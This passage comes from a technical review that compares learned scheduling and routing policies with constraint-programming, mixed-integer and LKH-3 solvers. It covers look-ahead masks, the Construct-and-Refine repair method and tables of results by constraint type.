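The natural solver for a job shop uses *constraint programming*. *Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) gives the standard model, whose unknowns are the operations' start times. An operation can't start until the previous one in its job has finished, and two operations on the same machine can't overlap. The solver searches possible start times and uses *propagation* to rule out those that would break a constraint.

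Propagation can use a deadline to reduce the search. In the workshop where job 2 has to be ready by hour 5, cutting and painting it take exactly 5 hours, so cutting has to start at hour 0. The cutting machine is then busy until hour 4, so job 1 can't start until then. The solver finds the only possible cutting order without trying any alternatives.

Van Remmerden and colleagues compared their policy with this kind of solver and with mixed-integer programming on Taillard's problems. Each solver had 30 minutes per problem. The figures are percentages above the best known makespan.

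| Jobs × machines | Most-work-remaining rule | Learned, one schedule | Learned, best of 100 | Mixed-integer program | Constraint programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 18.9 | 15.0 | 10.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 30 × 20 | 24.8 | 21.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 | 2.8 |
| 50 × 20 | 18.1 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 2.8 |
| 100 × 20 | 8.3 | 5.3 | 3.6 | 11.0 | 3.9 |
| All eight sizes | 19.4 | 15.2 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 2.0 |

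The learned policy beat the dispatching rule at every problem size, but constraint programming did far better at all except the largest. Beating dispatching rules by 1 or 2 per cent is a small gain when a common rule averages 19 per cent above the best known result.

The policy is much faster, though. On flexible job shops, it generated 100 schedules and kept the best in less than 4 seconds, while constraint programming took 10 to 25 minutes. Learned policies have also matched the solver on some of these problems. One of them, DANIEL, learns by trial and error in a simulator. On problems with 20 jobs and 10 machines, its schedules were about 1 per cent shorter than those OR-Tools found in 30 minutes.

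The type of solver also matters. *Exact SAT and Constraint Programming for Job Shop Scheduling* (2026) adds a limit on the workshop's total power use. For problems with up to ten jobs and 40 operations, constraint programming proved its schedules optimal in less than 25 seconds. Two mixed-integer solvers reached their one-hour limit on several problems, and one, Gurobi, found no valid schedule for three of the largest. The proofs also showed that some previously published makespans were shorter than the optimum, one by 45 time units, so no valid schedule for the problem as modelled could achieve them.

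Learned policies look better on large, specialised problems. *SLAB* (2026) trains one for factories that make building modules, where some operations have time lags between them. The constraint solver CP-SAT matched the policy within five seconds on every order of 10 modules. With 20 modules, it matched the policy on 64 per cent of orders within five minutes. With 50 or 80 modules, it never did, even after half an hour. On a sample of orders with 80 modules, the policy's schedules took 569 hours on average and the solver's took 616, although the solver had 16 processor cores for ten minutes.

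CP-SAT may not be the strongest solver to compare against at that size. *Agentic AI-Assisted Modeling for Production Scheduling* (2026) cites a test of four solvers on 332 job-shop problems in which no solver was best on every problem. Another solver, Hexaly, found the best schedules for problems with tens of thousands of operations.

These results also raise doubts about the comparison on workshops with breakdowns. Lassoued and colleagues left out solvers because a workshop has to react in real time. But if a solver can match a learned policy on a small problem within 5 seconds, it could replan after each breakdown and would be a better baseline than the average dispatching rule.

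### Looking further ahead than the next stop

The van's mask failed because it checked only the next trip. A better mask could also check whether the van could still go directly from that stop to each of the other customers on time. If the van went to A first, it would reach B too late, so this mask blocks A and leaves B as the only choice.

*Learning to Handle Complex Constraints for Vehicle Routing Problems* (Bi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) introduced a look-ahead mask of this kind, called Proactive Infeasibility Prevention (PIP). PIP also penalises lateness during training, and an enhanced version trains a second network to predict the mask.

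Looking one stop further ahead doesn't always prevent missed deadlines. Suppose a van has three customers to visit. B and C close at hour 11, and A closes at hour 14. From A, the van could reach either B or C at hour 8, so the look-ahead mask allows it to visit A first. But whichever it visits next, it reaches the other at hour 12, an hour late, so it has to visit A last.

An exact mask would have to check whether any complete route remains possible, and ten remaining customers can be visited in 3.6 million orders. Bi, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Efficient Constraint Handling in Neural Solvers for Routing Problems*, point out that computing such a mask is NP-hard. Single-vehicle routing with time windows is a much better test of learned safety than the job shop because the designer can write down every rule but can't quickly work out which actions are safe.

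### Building a route and then repairing it

Bi and colleagues' method, Construct-and-Refine (CaR), lets the policy make mistakes and then corrects them. It treats routing as a CMDP in which the cost must be zero. During training, it penalizes both total lateness and the number of late customers. Bi and colleagues call this a Lagrangian relaxation, although their printed formula gives the violations a fixed weight instead of a multiplier that changes during training.

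One part of the network builds complete routes, and another improves each route in 5 to 20 steps. A step might move a customer to another position in the route. With the three customers above, the route A, B, C reaches C an hour late. If A is moved to the end, the van reaches B, C and A at hours 4, 8 and 12, all on time.

The repairs can also pass through invalid routes to reach better ones. In one example with 50 customers, CaR found a valid route after one step, moved through invalid routes for the next eleven steps, and then found a shorter valid route.

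The builder and the repair step train together. When the repairs improve a route, the builder learns to imitate the result. An extra term in the training objective encourages the builder to produce varied routes, so that the repairs have different starting points. Joint training was essential. When Bi and colleagues trained the repair step on routes from a builder that was no longer being trained, 2.6 per cent of the final routes were invalid, compared with 0.00 per cent for CaR.

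The table compares the methods on 10,000 problems of each size, all of which have a valid route. LKH-3 is a leading hand-designed routing program, and POMO is a standard learned policy that builds routes one stop at a time. NeuOpt is a learned method that starts from random routes and improves them over thousands of steps. The gap is the extra route length compared with LKH-3's longer run.

| Method | Invalid, 50 customers | Gap | Total time | Invalid, 100 customers | Gap | Total time |
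|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3, 100 trials | 11.88% | 0.004% | 7 min | 31.05% | 0.103% | 27 min |
| LKH-3, 10,000 trials | 0.12% | – | 7 h | 0.13% | – | 1.4 days |
| OR-Tools | 65.72% | −0.001% | 2.4 h | 97.45% | 0.026% | 12 min |
| Visit whoever closes soonest | 72.55% | 1.534% | 4.5 s | 99.85% | 9.651% | 11.4 s |
| POMO with lateness penalties | 37.27% | 1.635% | 4 s | 38.22% | 1.959% | 14 s |
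| The same with PIP's mask | 2.67% | 0.177% | 7 s | 6.96% | 1.223% | 32 s |
| NeuOpt, 5,000 steps | 0.02% | 0.028% | 11.6 min | 0.02% | 0.123% | 30 min |
| CaR with PIP's mask, 20 steps | 0.00% | 0.005% | 52 s | 0.02% | 0.146% | 2.4 min |

Penalties alone left more than a third of the routes invalid. PIP's mask prevented most of these failures, and the repairs left about two invalid routes in 10,000 at the larger size. LKH-3's longer run failed on 12 or 13 problems of each size and took hundreds of times as long as CaR. With 100 customers, NeuOpt was as reliable as CaR and found slightly shorter routes, so CaR's main advantage there is speed.

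The gaps are a limited basis for comparing the methods because each covers only the problems for which that method found a valid route. OR-Tools therefore has almost no gap despite failing on two thirds of the smaller problems. The test problems also leave little room to shorten a route, because Bi and colleagues guarantee that a valid route exists by drawing a random route and placing the time windows around it. The best valid routes have an average length of 25.6, barely shorter than the total of about 26 for fifty trips between random points in a square with sides of length 1. The main difficulty is finding any valid order. Real delivery windows might leave more valid routes to choose from, which would make finding a short one more important.

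As in inventory control, this speed matters mainly to a company that plans thousands of cases at once. The learned methods process many routes in parallel on a graphics card.

A learned policy can also fail more often when the time windows change. Bi and colleagues trained PIP and CaR on problems with loose windows and tested them on problems with tight ones. With 100 customers, PIP failed on 31 per cent of problems, compared with 5 per cent when it had trained on tight windows. CaR failed on 3.5 per cent.

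A finished route is easy to check, so a planner can pass invalid ones to a slower solver. The solver can also do better when it starts from a learned policy's routes. With 50 customers and a fixed computing budget, LKH-3 failed on 61 per cent of problems when it started from random routes and on 0.2 per cent when it started from PIP's routes.

### When a strict mask makes routes worse

Time windows don't create dead ends if another vehicle can always leave the depot. When one vehicle can't reach a customer in time, the next can go there directly. A one-step mask then guarantees valid routes, as it does in the job shop.

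Bi and colleagues tested a problem of this kind with vehicle capacities, deliveries and collections, a maximum route length and time windows. The mask blocked more than 60 per cent of the customers. For 50 customers, the policy trained with the mask produced routes 9.2 per cent longer than OR-Tools'. When they removed the mask during training and penalised violations instead, the gap fell to 2.3 per cent. About 3 per cent of the routes then broke a limit, so CaR rebuilds its final routes with the mask on.

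With repairs included, CaR's routes were 0.5 per cent longer than OR-Tools' for 50 customers and 2.4 per cent shorter for 100. With 100 customers, CaR took 19 seconds for 1,000 problems, while OR-Tools took 3.5 hours.

The mask guaranteed a valid result but made learning worse, which complicates the view that designers should build the constraints into the policy from the start. When vehicle capacity was the only limit, the mask slightly improved the routes, so the harm seems to come from combining many limits that block most of the options.

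### Results by type of constraint

Without time windows, finding a valid route is easy, but learned policies still have trouble matching hand-designed programs. In *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026), the learned method L2R solved all 228 test problems with an average gap of 8.1 per cent, compared with 0.03 per cent for LKH-3. On the largest problems, L2R took about two and a half minutes and LKH-3 about four hours.

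The table below also includes results from the inventory and planning problems discussed earlier.

| Constraint | Does a one-step mask guarantee a valid plan? | How well learned policies do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared production capacity | Yes, because making less is always allowed | 1 to 3 per cent cheaper than tuned base-stock rules on the ASML problem | Simulations by Helm and colleagues |
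| Machines and the order of operations | Yes | 12 per cent above the best known makespan, compared with 2 per cent for constraint programming | Taillard's problems, in van Remmerden and colleagues |
| The same, with machine breakdowns | Yes | 1 per cent better than the average dispatching rule, but worse than some rules on two sizes | Simulations by Lassoued and colleagues, without a solver |
| Machines with time lags between operations | Yes, if the lags are only minimum waits | 8 per cent shorter schedules than CP-SAT with 80 modules, but no advantage with 10 | *SLAB* |
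| Transport and limited buffers | No, because full buffers can cause a deadlock | Better than two dispatching rules | Simulations by Hoss and colleagues, without a solver |
| Routing without time windows | Yes | About 8 per cent longer routes than LKH-3, but much faster on large problems | 228 problems in *Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* |
| Several vehicles with capacities and time windows | Yes, if another vehicle is always available | Between 0.5 per cent longer and 2.4 per cent shorter routes than OR-Tools | 1,000 generated problems of each size, in Bi and colleagues |
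| One vehicle with strict time windows | No, and an exact mask is NP-hard | At most 0.02 per cent invalid routes with repairs, but over a third with penalties alone | 10,000 generated problems of each size, in Bi and colleagues |
| Minimum on and off times for generators | Yes, for these limits alone | Best passing policies 11 to 19 per cent worse than the optimum | One small case with and without a network, in Ramanujam and colleagues |
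| Minimum batch sizes with limits on stock | No, because a batch can overfill a tank when it finishes later | No algorithm passed, but the way the policy expresses its actions may be partly to blame | One small plant, in Ramanujam and colleagues |
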